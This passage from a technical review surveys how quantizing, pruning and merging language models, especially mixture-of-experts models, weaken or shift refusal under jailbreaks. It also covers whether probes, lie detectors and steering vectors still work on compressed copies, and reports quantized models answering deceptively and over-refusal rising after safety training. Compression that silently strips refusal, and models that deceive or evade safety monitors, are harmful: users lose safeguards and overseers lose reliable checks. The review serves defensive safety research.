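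Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) measured social bias in quantized dense models in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*. Most of the changes on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were small and went in both directions, and Qwen's combined score on StereoSet, a test of stereotyped associations, improved with all five methods. Gemma-7B changed more. Overall, these results are milder than the paper's conclusion that quantization consistently makes dense models less fair.

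### The case that it is not

Kadadekar's audit also contains some of the largest recorded losses. It covers 51 combinations of model and format, including the unquantized versions. In nine of them, refusal fell by at least 10 points while text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved. A developer who checked quality first and tested safety only if something looked wrong would have approved all nine.

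Seven of the nine were among the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ. The largest drop was in a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68.2 points while its BERTScore, which measures how close a text's meaning is to a reference answer, rose by 8.5. The size of these losses depends on how refusals are counted. By the AI judge's labels, no GPTQ copy changed by more than 51.4 points. A second AI judge relabelled 11,470 responses without overturning any of the nine cases, but no human checked them.

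Perplexity can fail to reflect a loss of refusal, as BERTScore did. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou quantized the KV cache, which holds intermediate results that a model stores while it generates text, and left the weights unchanged. Mistral-7B, a dense model, lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

Written answers can also reveal changes that multiple-choice tests don't. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found no sign on multiple-choice tests that 4-bit quantization harmed the alignment of the dense Qwen3-4B more than its general abilities. In written answers, however, the quantized model went along with 53.7% of deceptive requests, up from 42.7% before quantization. It also complied with 19.0% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests that a model should refuse, up from 14.7%. With 300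 prompts per test, the rise in deception is probably real, but the SORRY-Bench result could be due to chance.

### What explains the disagreement

These are 4-bit results for dense models, with a positive number for a change toward unsafe behavior:

| Study | Model | Test | Change by method, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | Llama-3.2-3B | Plain harmful requests | AWQ +22.7, GPTQ +20.9 |
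| Kaya | Llama-3.2-3B | Jailbreak prompts | Simple rounding −10.3 |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Unsafe questions | QUIK −0.2, AWQ +3.6, QuIP# +8.6 |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Unsafe questions | AWQ +1.7, QuIP# +5.3, QUIK +8.4 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | SORRY-Bench | AWQ −3.7, simple rounding +4.3 |

No method is safest for every model. QUIK did best of the three on Llama-3.1-8B and worst on Mistral-7B. Results for a single model can also differ between studies, as Llama-3.2-3B refused much less often in one and complied much less often in another. Even the same model and method can give different results. AWQ lowered Mistral-7B's refusal rate by 15.9 points in Kadadekar's audit but its share of safe answers by only 1.7 points in Kharinaev and colleagues' tests, although the prompts, and possibly the versions of the model, were different.

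Kaya's main experiment suggests why. If only the size of the rounding error mattered, any random change of the same size would affect refusal in a similar way. Kaya therefore built models with the weights

$$W(t) = W + t\,(\hat W - W)$$

where *W* is the original and Ŵ the 4-bit version. Setting *t* to 1 gives the 4-bit copy, 0 gives the original, and −1 gives a mirror image with every error reversed. Further models had the same errors in shuffled positions, or random errors of equal size.

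Llama-3.2-3B, quantized to 4 bits by simple rounding, complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm. But in a different test, Kaya gave Qwen2.5-3B the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, and the 4-bit copy continued into harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original.

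Random and shuffled errors moved the models by up to several points in either direction, but their effects averaged close to zero. The real error had a consistent effect that grew roughly in proportion to *t* and changed sign when *t* did. Even half the real error made Llama comply 5.8 points less often, although it hardly changed the model's predictions of ordinary text. The effect therefore depends on the particular pattern of rounding errors, which varies with the weights, the method and its settings. This would explain why audits of different copies disagree. However, the evidence is two shifts in small dense models, and nobody has repeated the experiment on an MoE model.

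#### Bit width

The number of bits limits how large a change in safety behavior is likely to be but doesn't determine its direction. In Kadadekar's audit, llama.cpp formats changed refusal by less than 3 points at 4 to 8 bits, by up to 8.2 points at 3 bits, and by up to 16.4 points at 2 bits. Among formats with similar bit counts, other choices matter more. Q4_K_M, which uses 5.0 bits per weight including scales, had no significant effect on Qwen2.5-3B, while another 5.0-bit format raised harmful continuations by 4.1 points.

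The quantization method can matter more than the number of bits. Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B to 2 bits with AQLM, which rounds weights in small groups instead of one at a time, lowered its share of safe answers by 4.0 points, while quantizing it to 4 bits with QuIP# lowered the share by 8.6 points.

#### The test and the judge

Some of the disagreement comes from tests that don't measure refusal. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety, so a compressed model could lose all its refusals and still pass. The original Llama-3.1-8B and a version with refusal deliberately removed both scored 73.9 on it, even though the linguists judged 37.0% of the altered model's written answers to be unsafe.

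Tests that score written answers have problems too. When Kaya labelled pairs of answers without knowing which copy of the model wrote them, the increase in harmful answers for Qwen2.5-3B was 19.4 points (margin of error 6 to 33), compared with 6.2 from the automated judge. Most answers had hit the 128-token limit. Kaya counted an answer as harmful once it had clearly begun to comply, while the judge tended to require harmful content that the truncated answers never reached.

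Incoherent text can also cause the opposite error, making a model look less safe than it is. The small Qwen3-1.7B's compliance with unsafe requests seemed to rise from 56.7% to 77.6% when it was quantized to 4 bits. But Agnihotri and colleagues also found that its share of incoherent responses rose from 3.1% to 42%, so some of the apparent compliance is probably repeated text.

Al Hakim and colleagues tested models in English, Korean and Arabic and found that quantization reduced safety more outside English. An English-only test may therefore underestimate the effect on a multilingual model.

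A quick screen of how copies word their refusals may help decide which to test first. In Kadadekar's audit, copies that lost refusals also began their remaining refusals in more varied ways, with a correlation of −0.78 between the growth in distinct openings and the change in refusal. A score built from four features of this kind flagged all nine dangerous copies and one borderline case, and rated 23 of the 45 quantized copies as low risk. Kadadekar tuned the score on these same copies, so it would need new thresholds elsewhere, and it has not been tested on MoE models.

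### Why dense results may not carry over

In an MoE model, some experts may process very little calibration text, and rounding can send a token to a different expert. Dense models have neither problem. The change in routing could affect refusal, because Potraghloo and colleagues raised harmful compliance in three MoE models just by replacing the last selected expert with the next in rank. So the reassuring results for Q4_K_M on dense models are weak evidence about an MoE checkpoint in the same format.

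The few MoE results don't settle the question. Apart from Szentmiklossy and colleagues' abstract, they come from Potraghloo and colleagues, who tested a 4-bit Qwen1.5-MoE. Under jailbreaks, it answered clearly fewer harmful requests than the original, so its safety behavior improved rather than staying the same. They also tested Qwen2-57B, but only as a 4-bit GPTQ copy, so those results can't show the effect of quantization.

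In a review of earlier work, Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that quantization-aware training, which trains a model to work at low precision, tends to weaken safety alignment, whereas results for ordinary quantization are mixed. They point out that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Retraining a finished MoE model to fit into 4 bits carries this risk. The original files of K2 Thinking and Kimi K3 are already 4-bit, so any such effect is part of their baseline.

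## Where refusal is computed and how it can be protected

If developers knew which parts of a model produce its refusals, they could check beforehand whether compressing it would damage those parts. Researchers disagree about how small the parts are. Some have found that losing a handful of experts weakens refusal, so deleting or averaging those experts would weaken it too. Others have found that the router picks much the same experts whether the model refuses or complies. If so, counting how often each expert is used would be a poor way to find the ones that matter for refusal.

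### Evidence for a few critical experts

In the best-known result, Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025, *SAFEX*) switched off 12 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the model's refusal rate fell by 22%. They had chosen experts that were consistently active on plain harmful requests but not on jailbroken versions of them.

Random pruning would rarely spare all 12 experts. Removing a quarter of the model's experts would delete three of the 12 on average, and would spare all 12 only about 3% of the time (0.75¹²). Removing half would delete six on average.

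Real pruning methods don't choose experts at random, though, and these experts are among those activated most often by harmful requests. Lai and colleagues also found that harmless requests activate experts in a similar pattern to plain harmful ones, so a frequency score computed on ordinary conversations would probably keep many of the 12. Given this similarity, some of the 12 may simply handle plainly worded requests of any kind, and a model that loses them may refuse less because it interprets requests less accurately.

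In *MESA*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to accidental damage, disabling either random experts or the five or ten most active on safety prompts. (This MESA, short for MoE Safety Alignment, is unrelated to Kapusuzoglu and colleagues' pruning method of the same name.) In most settings, disabling the most active experts reduced safety more. But on a set of difficult jailbreaks, Qwen3-30B-A3B became much less safe even when the experts were chosen at random, though it lost little safety on simpler requests. DeepSeek-V2-Lite lost more safety on the simpler requests than on the difficult ones. A list of critical experts based on one kind of prompt may therefore miss experts that matter for another.

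### Evidence that routing follows the topic

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, ran a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful request through three models. Their routing to experts was more similar than that of two refusals of different requests. Instructing a model to refuse harmless tasks hardly changed its routing. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical routing, was 0.035 for coding tasks and 0.010 for translation, and switching between coding and translation changed the routing far more. The divergence was 0.10 between harmful requests and harmless ones with the same topic and structure, compared with about 0.23 for random pairs.

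The last result is less clear-cut than the others, since the matched pairs still diverged more than 40% as much as the random ones, although some of that divergence must come from the words that differ within each pair. The comparison of answers can't show which experts at the end of the prompt led the model to refuse, because both answers follow the same prompt. That matters because in most of the models that Potraghloo and colleagues tested, the first token of the answer largely determines whether the model refuses. *RASET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about defeating refusal, reports the same pattern, but its team overlaps with the first group and used similar tests, so this is hardly independent support.

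A few experts could be essential to refusal even if routing is unrelated to it. Suppose expert A processes 30% of the tokens in both harmful and harmless prompts, and its output pushes the hidden state 2 units toward refusal, but only on the harmful ones. Expert B processes 10% of the tokens in harmful prompts and 2% in harmless ones, and always pushes by 0.5. Comparing token counts between the two kinds of prompts would identify B and miss A. But the average push that separates harmful from harmless prompts is 0.6 for A (0.30 × 2) and only 0.04 for B (0.08 × 0.5), so deleting A would do 15 times as much damage.

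Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, weakened refusal in GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral-8x7B and OLMoE by intervening on a whole layer, then measured how much of the effect they could reproduce using the output of a single expert. When they were free to choose the layer and token position, one expert reproduced 78% of the effect on average. At the position that worked best for the whole layer, one expert reproduced only 54%, which suggests that much of the signal there comes from attention and earlier layers. Counting which experts fire more often on harmful prompts was not a reliable way to find the signal.

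The experts' contribution also varied with the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. At that same position, signals from the experts reproduced 76% of the effect without a system prompt but only 46% with one that contained safety instructions. Refusal may depend less on the experts when such instructions are present, so a pruned copy that refuses well under a safety prompt should also be tested without one.

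Social bias seems to be even harder to isolate. Lee and Choi (2026), in *Routing Sensitivity Without Controllability*, disabled ten experts at a time in OLMoE and measured the change in two scores. One was accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the other was how often the model preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite:

| Experts disabled | TruthfulQA | Preference for stereotypes |
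|---|---|---|
| Ten most sensitive to demographic words | −6.3 | −8.6 |
| Ten at random, on average | −2.7 | −3.6 |
| Ten least sensitive | −0.3 | −1.6 |

The experts that react most to words such as "female" also matter most for factual accuracy, so a developer can't remove the bias and keep the knowledge by choosing among whole experts. The test had only 300 factual questions, so the gap between the first two rows is about 11 answers. Lee and Choi assume that refusal is more localized than bias, but they didn't test this.

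### Shared and routed experts

Since expert pruning leaves shared experts alone, a model that refuses mainly through them ought to be safer to prune. Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, looked for neurons that react differently to harmful and harmless prompts in four models. Such neurons were somewhat rarer in shared experts than in routed ones, with densities of 0.63 to 0.89 times those in the routed experts. The researchers then removed these neurons from one kind of expert at a time and measured the harmful compliance rate on 720 plain requests. The table gives the highest rate from several ways of choosing the neurons:

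| Model | Nothing removed | Removed from shared experts | Removed from routed experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% | 32.4% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3% | 60.3% | 74.2% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% | 14.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% | 5.7% | 5.9% |

In three of the models, refusal depends more on the routed experts, the ones that pruning deletes. Qwen3.5 hardly changed in either case. This result doesn't support Meng and colleagues' view that Qwen3.5's safety lies mostly in routed experts. The model may have spare capacity for refusal, or it may refuse through attention or through neurons that the search missed.

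A large shared expert does not guarantee that refusal is protected either. Qwen1.5-MoE has a shared expert with 5,632 neurons, as many as the four routed experts it runs for each token combined. Yet its harmful compliance rose the most of any model when Potraghloo and colleagues ran three routed experts instead of four.

### Whether the damage is predictable

The counts of experts or neurons in these studies cannot show that a planned compression will preserve refusal, but a count can still indicate a risk if the experts marked for deletion handle an unusually large share of the tokens around refusals.

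Testing a pruning plan is easier than predicting its effect. Anyone who can load the original model can block the router from selecting the experts marked for removal, then run the refusal test. The result is the same as for the pruned checkpoint, because one-shot pruning changes nothing else. Merging and quantization change the weights, so the maker has to build the compressed model before testing it.

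### Spreading refusal over more experts

If refusal is fragile because it relies on few experts, a developer could train more experts to refuse. Sun and colleagues' MoE Safety Alignment does this in three steps.

1. It ranks all experts by how often the router selects them on a mixture of safety and general prompts. An expert at percentile *f*, where 0 is the busiest, gets the cost

$$C(f) = \frac{1}{(f+s)\,(100-f)^2}$$

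With *s* = 20, the setting for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the penalty for training an expert is lowest at the 20th percentile, counting from the most used. The penalty is 1.3 times as high for the most used experts and 23 times as high for those at the 90th percentile. Sun and colleagues reason that the most used experts already refuse well, while training rarely used ones does the most harm to general ability.

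2. An optimization program weighs these costs against how often the model already uses each expert, and selects 10 to 15% of the experts.

3. The selected experts learn from examples of safe answers while the router learns to use them. If the original router gives expert *i* probability *p_i*, its new target is

$$\pi_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{-C_i/\varepsilon}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{-C_j/\varepsilon}}$$

where ε sets how closely the target follows the original. Suppose two experts have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the exponential factor is 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second. The targets are then 0.43 and 0.57. On general text, the method sets every cost to zero, so the target is simply the original routing.

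These are the share of safe answers on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, and the accuracy on other tests:

| Model | Training | Safe answers | Grade-school math | Coding (MBPP+) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | None | 43.4 | 56.0 | 46.2 | 21.2 |
| | All weights | 77.7 | 16.2 | 34.4 | 30.8 |
| | MoE Safety Alignment | 90.9 | 66.1 | 45.6 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | None | 75.3 | 96.7 | 75.6 | 54.0 |
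| | All weights | 95.0 | 65.6 | 62.4 | 40.4 |
| | MoE Safety Alignment | 97.7 | 96.4 | 69.4 | 49.5 |

The method is clearly better than training all the weights, although full training did so badly at math that it is a weak baseline. With the method, Qwen3 lost about six points in coding and nearly five in science. The tests don't measure over-refusal, so some of the added safety could come from refusing harmless requests.

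When Sun and colleagues disabled experts, the trained models generally stayed safer than the originals. When they halved the weight of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's routed experts relative to its shared ones, the trained model still gave 93.1% safe answers on WildJailbreak, compared with 40.2% for the original. This is encouraging for runtime expert reduction, which also lowers the routed weight in this model, but disabling a few experts is a much milder change than deleting a quarter of them.

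### Anchoring refusal in the shared expert

Meng and colleagues take the opposite approach and concentrate the training in the one component that every token passes through. Their method, SEAL, attaches a small adapter to each matrix of the shared experts. An adapter is a product of two thin matrices that is added to the original weights. Everything else stays frozen, so the training changes at most 0.25% of the parameters. The training data are 41,251 requests, each with a safe answer *y_s* and an unsafe one *y_u*. For each request *x*, the training minimizes

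$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_s|x)}{\pi_0(y_s|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_u|x)}{\pi_0(y_u|x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the probability the trained model gives an answer, π₀ is the probability the original model gives it, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the safe answer becomes more likely, and the unsafe one less likely, than in the original model. After training, the developer adds the adapters to the weights, so the model runs as fast as before.

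These are the harmful compliance rates before and after the training. The last two columns are for models that have also lost the safety-related neurons in their routed experts:

| Model | Plain requests | Jailbreaks | Plain, neurons removed | Jailbreaks, neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5 → 15.6 | 66.4 → 57.5 | 39.4 → 14.8 | 67.1 → 56.0 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3 → 8.5 | 70.1 → 46.8 | 74.2 → 13.8 | 88.1 → 54.9 |
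| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 → 2.4 | 53.6 → 33.8 | 48.0 → 25.5 | 58.2 → 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8 → 1.1 | 31.9 → 24.0 | 5.9 → 13.2 | 38.2 → 49.1 |

Average accuracy on five general tests fell by less than one point on every model. But the training made Qwen3.5 less robust to losing routed neurons. It had the same effect on GLM, though only slightly and only under jailbreaks. Meng and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.5's shared expert, with only 512 neurons, is too small to make up for what the routed experts lose, and that the training may have altered the routing. A developer who tested only the intact Qwen3.5 would see a clear improvement and miss the new weakness, which pruning might well expose.

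Where the training is applied does seem to matter. On Qwen1.5-MoE, a variant of SEAL, which trains the shared expert, lowered harmful compliance on plain requests to 13.1%. The same training lowered it only to 22.2% when applied to three routed experts, with about as many trainable parameters, and to 18.8% when applied to ten. Training the shared expert and three routed experts together lowered it the most, to 8.2%. Like Sun and colleagues, this team didn't measure over-refusal. SEAL doesn't work on models without shared experts, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, OLMoE and Mixtral.

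### Repairing experts without rerouting

Safety gains from training all the weights of a mixture-of-experts model can be fragile, because the router may learn to send harmful requests to experts that already refuse while the other experts stay unchanged. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tested for this in OLMoE by forcing the trained model to process each prompt with the original model's routing. Under three kinds of jailbreak, the share of harmless answers fell from 99–100% to 54–61%, so nearly half of those answers had depended on the new routing.

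Quantization also changes routes, but mostly by swapping experts with nearly equal scores, which is much less drastic than restoring all the old routes. Still, a model that became safe by changing its routes seems riskier to compress.

Liang and colleagues' method separates the two kinds of learning:

1. It pairs harmful requests that the model refuses with jailbroken versions that it answers.
2. It finds the experts that are more active on the jailbroken versions, about 10 to 15% of each layer.
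3. It trains only those experts to refuse, with the router frozen.
4. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to treat a jailbroken request like the plain one.
5. It repeats these steps with new batches.

After training on all three jailbreaks, OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B gave harmless answers 98 to 100% of the time. Restoring the old routing in OLMoE lowered that rate by only 4 to 6 points. General accuracy barely fell, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 17% to 24% on OLMoE and from 5% to 24% on Qwen3. Training all the weights had raised over-refusal to between 50% and 97%.

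The researchers also reset the repaired experts to their old weights, which cut harmless answers from 100% to 31%. Resetting the same number of random experts lowered the rate only to 92%, but most of those experts had never been trained and so had little to reset, which weakens the comparison as evidence that refusal is localized. In a more informative test, they moved the repaired experts into the original model, and harmless answers rose from 10% to 74%. The repair lies mainly in those experts, so pruning them later could undo much of it.

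The main experiments for the three methods don't cover ordinary expert pruning, merging or quantization. SEAL has a structural advantage because expert pruning never deletes a shared expert. MoE Safety Alignment favors experts that are used fairly often, which pruning by frequency would tend to keep. A developer could also apply any of these methods after pruning, when no more experts will be deleted, but would need hardware that can train the pruned model.

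### Protection without training

The simplest safeguard is to exempt chosen experts from pruning. Sparing 12 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B takes no extra memory if 12 others are removed instead. Sparing an eighth of the experts in each layer while still removing half of the total means deleting 57% of the rest, probably including some that matter for other abilities. In merging, an exempt expert forms a group of its own. An exempt expert's weights stay the same, but its inputs change, because it receives altered hidden states from earlier layers and some tokens that would have gone to deleted experts.

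Routing counts predict refusal poorly, so the choice of exempt experts should also use the experts' outputs. One option is to compute a score like REAP's only on the last token of refused prompts and the first few tokens of the refusals. The maker would keep an expert if it ranks high on either this score or the general one, because averaging the two could still let an expert specialized for refusal fall below the cutoff.

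Storing shared experts at higher precision adds little to a model's file size. Those in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B have about 126 million parameters, so storing them at 16 bits instead of 4 adds about 0.19 GB, or 1% of the file. Early layers could also be kept at higher precision. In OLMoE, 86 to 96% of the experts that Liang and colleagues' method chose to repair were in the first four of 16 layers, and Sakthivel and colleagues found that quantizing those same layers caused most of the rise in loss. Keeping these layers at 16 bits would raise the model's average from 4 bits to 7, losing a good part of the space saved by quantization.

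Giving extra precision to the weights that matter most for general accuracy may not protect refusal, which may depend on different weights. QUIK, which leaves the most sensitive weights unrounded, preserved the safety of one dense model but not of another.

Adding refusals to the calibration set is the easiest protection, although a modest share of them may do little under some pruning scores. The evidence on routing suggests choosing refusals from a range of topics. If refusing a question about fraud mostly uses the experts for finance and law, and refusing one about weapons uses those for chemistry, then a thousand refusals on one subject would leave the experts for other subjects unprotected. The set should also include harmless questions on the same subjects, so that compression preserves the model's ability to tell harmful questions from harmless ones.

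To test whether exempting certain experts from compression protects refusal, a developer can build two compressed copies of the same size, one that exempts the chosen experts and one that exempts the same number of random experts. If both copies refuse equally many harmful requests and answer equally many harmless ones, the choice of experts made no difference.

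## Using a compressed checkpoint in place of the original in research

Most people who load a compressed checkpoint for research want to learn something about the original model, such as how it refuses, but only the compressed copy fits on their hardware. Whether a finding carries over to the original depends on the claim and on the kind of compression.

### The case for compressed copies

Compressed copies let far more people study the internals of large models. At 16 bits, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B takes up about 244 GB and needs at least four 80 GB GPUs. A 4-bit copy takes up about 65 GB and fits on one. Research on model internals leans towards small models. Trained lenses translate a model's hidden states into the words it is about to produce. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) reports, for example, that earlier researchers had applied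 these lenses only to models of up to 20 billion parameters.

Many people also run the compressed copies. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, calls 4-bit serving standard. A researcher who wants to know what users of a 4-bit file will encounter should test that file, and any results from the 16-bit original need to be checked against it.

A downloaded copy stays the same, so other groups can repeat the work exactly, whereas a hosting company can change a model without telling anyone. A compressed copy also costs less to run, so a group can try a thousand interventions on it and then test the best three on the original.

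None of this makes a number measured on the copy true of the original, and some claims transfer much better than others.

### Which claims carry over

| Claim about the original | Pruned copy | Merged copy | Copy quantized to 4 or 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A behavior can occur | A lead to check | A weak lead | A good lead |
| How often it occurs | No | No | Only after a paired test |
| Which experts produce it | Candidates among the survivors | No, for merged experts | Candidates to check |
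| Which direction produces it | A candidate | A candidate | Probably close at 8 bits, less so at 4 |
| A capability is absent | No | No | Weak evidence |

To show that the original model can do something, a researcher needs one example from the original. If a compressed copy lies to a user in a test scenario, the researcher can easily run the same scenario on the original, because this requires only the model's answers, not its hidden states. If the original never lies in 100 independent attempts, its true rate of lying in that scenario could still be as high as about 3%.

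A rate measured on a compressed checkpoint is harder to transfer to the original, because compression can raise the rate in one copy and lower it in another, even when both copies use the same number of bits. Transferring it requires comparing the checkpoint with the original on the same prompts, as in the paired refusal test.

Claims about individual experts depend more than other claims on the kind of compression used. A survey of a pruned copy misses the deleted experts and can also be wrong about those that remain. Suppose the original sends harmful requests to expert A, while expert B ranks just too low to be used. If pruning deletes A, those requests go to B instead. Disabling B in the copy then stops it from refusing, so B looks like the refusal expert, even though disabling B in the original has no effect on refusals.

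Pruning can also make a behavior look more localized than it is. If experts A and B both run in the original model and either is enough to produce a refusal, the original still refuses after losing one, but a copy without A depends entirely on B. Researchers can also mistake one expert for another, because pruning software usually renumbers the surviving experts, so expert 40 in the copy may be expert 77 in the original.

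Merging adds functions that the original model never had. If one expert has a neuron for French and another has a neuron for legal terms, their average may respond weakly to both, and a researcher could mistake it for a neuron about French law. The router's behavior is also misleading. In the extreme case that Lasby and colleagues described, one merged expert replaces 65 of a layer's 128 experts. It receives all the tokens routed to those 65, so it would look like a hub for the whole layer.

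Quantization keeps every expert and neuron, so each has a counterpart in the original. It changes how accurately they compute and, sometimes, which experts run. In the quantized OLMoE that Sakthivel and colleagues tested, the top few experts for each token hardly ever changed. Claims about a token's highest-ranked experts should therefore be more likely to hold for the original than claims about the lowest-ranked expert selected. If the developer released the model at 4 bits, as with Kimi K3, the 4-bit checkpoint is itself the original, so findings from it apply directly.

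### Whether probes and directions carry over

There seem to be no published tests of whether a probe, sparse autoencoder, steering vector or lie detector made for a full MoE model also works on a pruned, merged or quantized copy. In the closest result, Potraghloo and colleagues repaired refusal along a direction computed in the original model, but they only ran fewer experts per token, which leaves every weight unchanged. The rest of the evidence comes from dense models, most with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

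#### Probes and lie detectors

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's hidden state, such as whether a request is harmful. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze the probes, and ran them on altered versions of the same models. Duan measured their performance by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one.

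| Change to the model | Median change in AUC | Probes that lost 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit rounding with bitsandbytes | −0.002 | 1.5% |
| GPTQ or AWQ | −0.006 | 3.3% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% |
| Fine-tuning with an adapter | −0.037 | 43.3% |
| Fine-tuning with an adapter on a 4-bit model | −0.057 | 53.8% |

Quantization alone hardly affected the probes, but fine-tuning often degraded them. Existing probes may therefore be unreliable on copies that were retrained after compression, for instance to recover accuracy. New probes trained on the altered models recovered most of the lost performance, so the models still held most of the information but represented it differently. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and those for refusal the least.

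A probe can become less accurate on a compressed checkpoint even if its AUC stays the same. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change when they all shift equally. When Varshney simulated such a shift, accuracy at the old threshold fell from 73.5% to 55.0%, and choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the loss. When the signal had instead become weaker relative to the noise, a new threshold recovered only 17 to 37%. A researcher can tell these two problems apart by plotting the compressed model's scores against the original's on the same prompts.

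Lie detectors that read hidden states also seem to work after quantization. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) reports that quantized models often gave false answers when prompts encouraged deception, but probes could still detect the truth in their hidden states about as well as before quantization. Pruning appears to do more harm. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) examined the internal states that lie detectors use. In a review of such work, Yamaguchi and colleagues write that pruning dense models disrupts the features needed for robust lie detection.

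#### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can often tell what a feature responds to, such as a topic or a tone. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) applied the same SAE to Gemma-2-2B and to quantized copies of it, using the same text. It counted a feature as surviving if the feature's activity in the copy correlated above 0.9 with its activity in the original.

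| Bits | Change in perplexity | Features that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved even though almost a fifth of the features had changed. The rounding was crude, with a single scale for each row of weights, so a 4-bit copy made with GPTQ and small groups should preserve more than 12% of the features, though it is unknown how many more. Features with the highest peak activity survived most often. At 6 bits, 92% of the top quarter survived, compared with 5% of the bottom quarter.

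Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, got a more reassuring result using a looser standard. They set half of the weights in the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B to zero. SAEs trained on the original models reconstructed the pruned models' activations nearly as well as SAEs newly trained on the pruned models. But an SAE can reconstruct a hidden state well even if individual features now respond to different words, so a claim about a particular feature still needs the feature-by-feature comparison.

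#### Directions

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's hidden states to change its behavior. Like the refusal direction, it is usually the difference between two average hidden states. Bhandari and Wade (2026) computed steering vectors separately for the original, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of four models in *Steering Under Compression*. The quantized versions' vectors had a cosine similarity with the original's of 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 at 4 bits, where 1 means the directions are identical.

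These numbers look high, but they are hard to interpret without a baseline. Even two estimates from the same model differ, because each uses a limited number of prompts. If a researcher has *n* prompts of each kind and computes the direction once from each half of them, Varshney gives the expected similarity as

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}$$

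Here *d* is the number of entries in the hidden state, and ρ is the distance between the two averages divided by the typical spread of a single entry. For the refusal direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B, *d* was 1,536, ρ was about 61 and *n* was 89, so κ was about 218 and the expected similarity was 0.982.

The 8-bit copy's direction had a similarity of 0.9999 with the original's, showing no sign of movement. The 4-bit copy's direction had a similarity of 0.965, which means it had turned by about 15 degrees. Sampling noise doesn't explain this turn, because directions from two halves of the prompts within the 4-bit copy had an average similarity of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) had earlier reported a similarity of 0.996 for a larger model. Varshney points out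 that the paper doesn't give the number of prompts used, so readers can't tell whether the shift is larger than chance would produce.

A turn of 15 degrees may not matter in practice. Pushing along the turned direction still delivers about 96% of the intended push, plus a sideways push about a quarter as large as the intended one. Only an intervention can show whether the sideways push is harmless. *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) tested a steering method that makes two 2-billion-parameter models less toxic. On the 4-bit copies, maps fitted on the original models did not result in significantly more toxicity than maps fitted on the copies themselves.

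Compressing a model can change its unsteered behavior more than it changes the effect of steering. Quantizing to 4 bits made both of Makarov's models more toxic before any steering, though only one increase held up under stricter statistical analysis. In Bhandari and Wade's experiments, the 4-bit Mistral-7B solved 36.5% of grade-school math problems without steering, compared with 54.5% for the original. Researchers who steered only the compressed copy could easily attribute that loss to steering.

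Pruning individual weights seems to disturb directions more than quantization does. Chhabra and Khalili found that the place in the model that yields the refusal direction changed in most of their pruned models and in none of the quantized ones. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on models with whole experts removed, which is a different operation from pruning weights.

### When the copy lacks a capability

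Safety researchers sometimes need to show that a model can't do something, such as help make a biological weapon. Testing a pruned copy is a poor way to show this, because the original model may have the ability in experts that were deleted from the copy.

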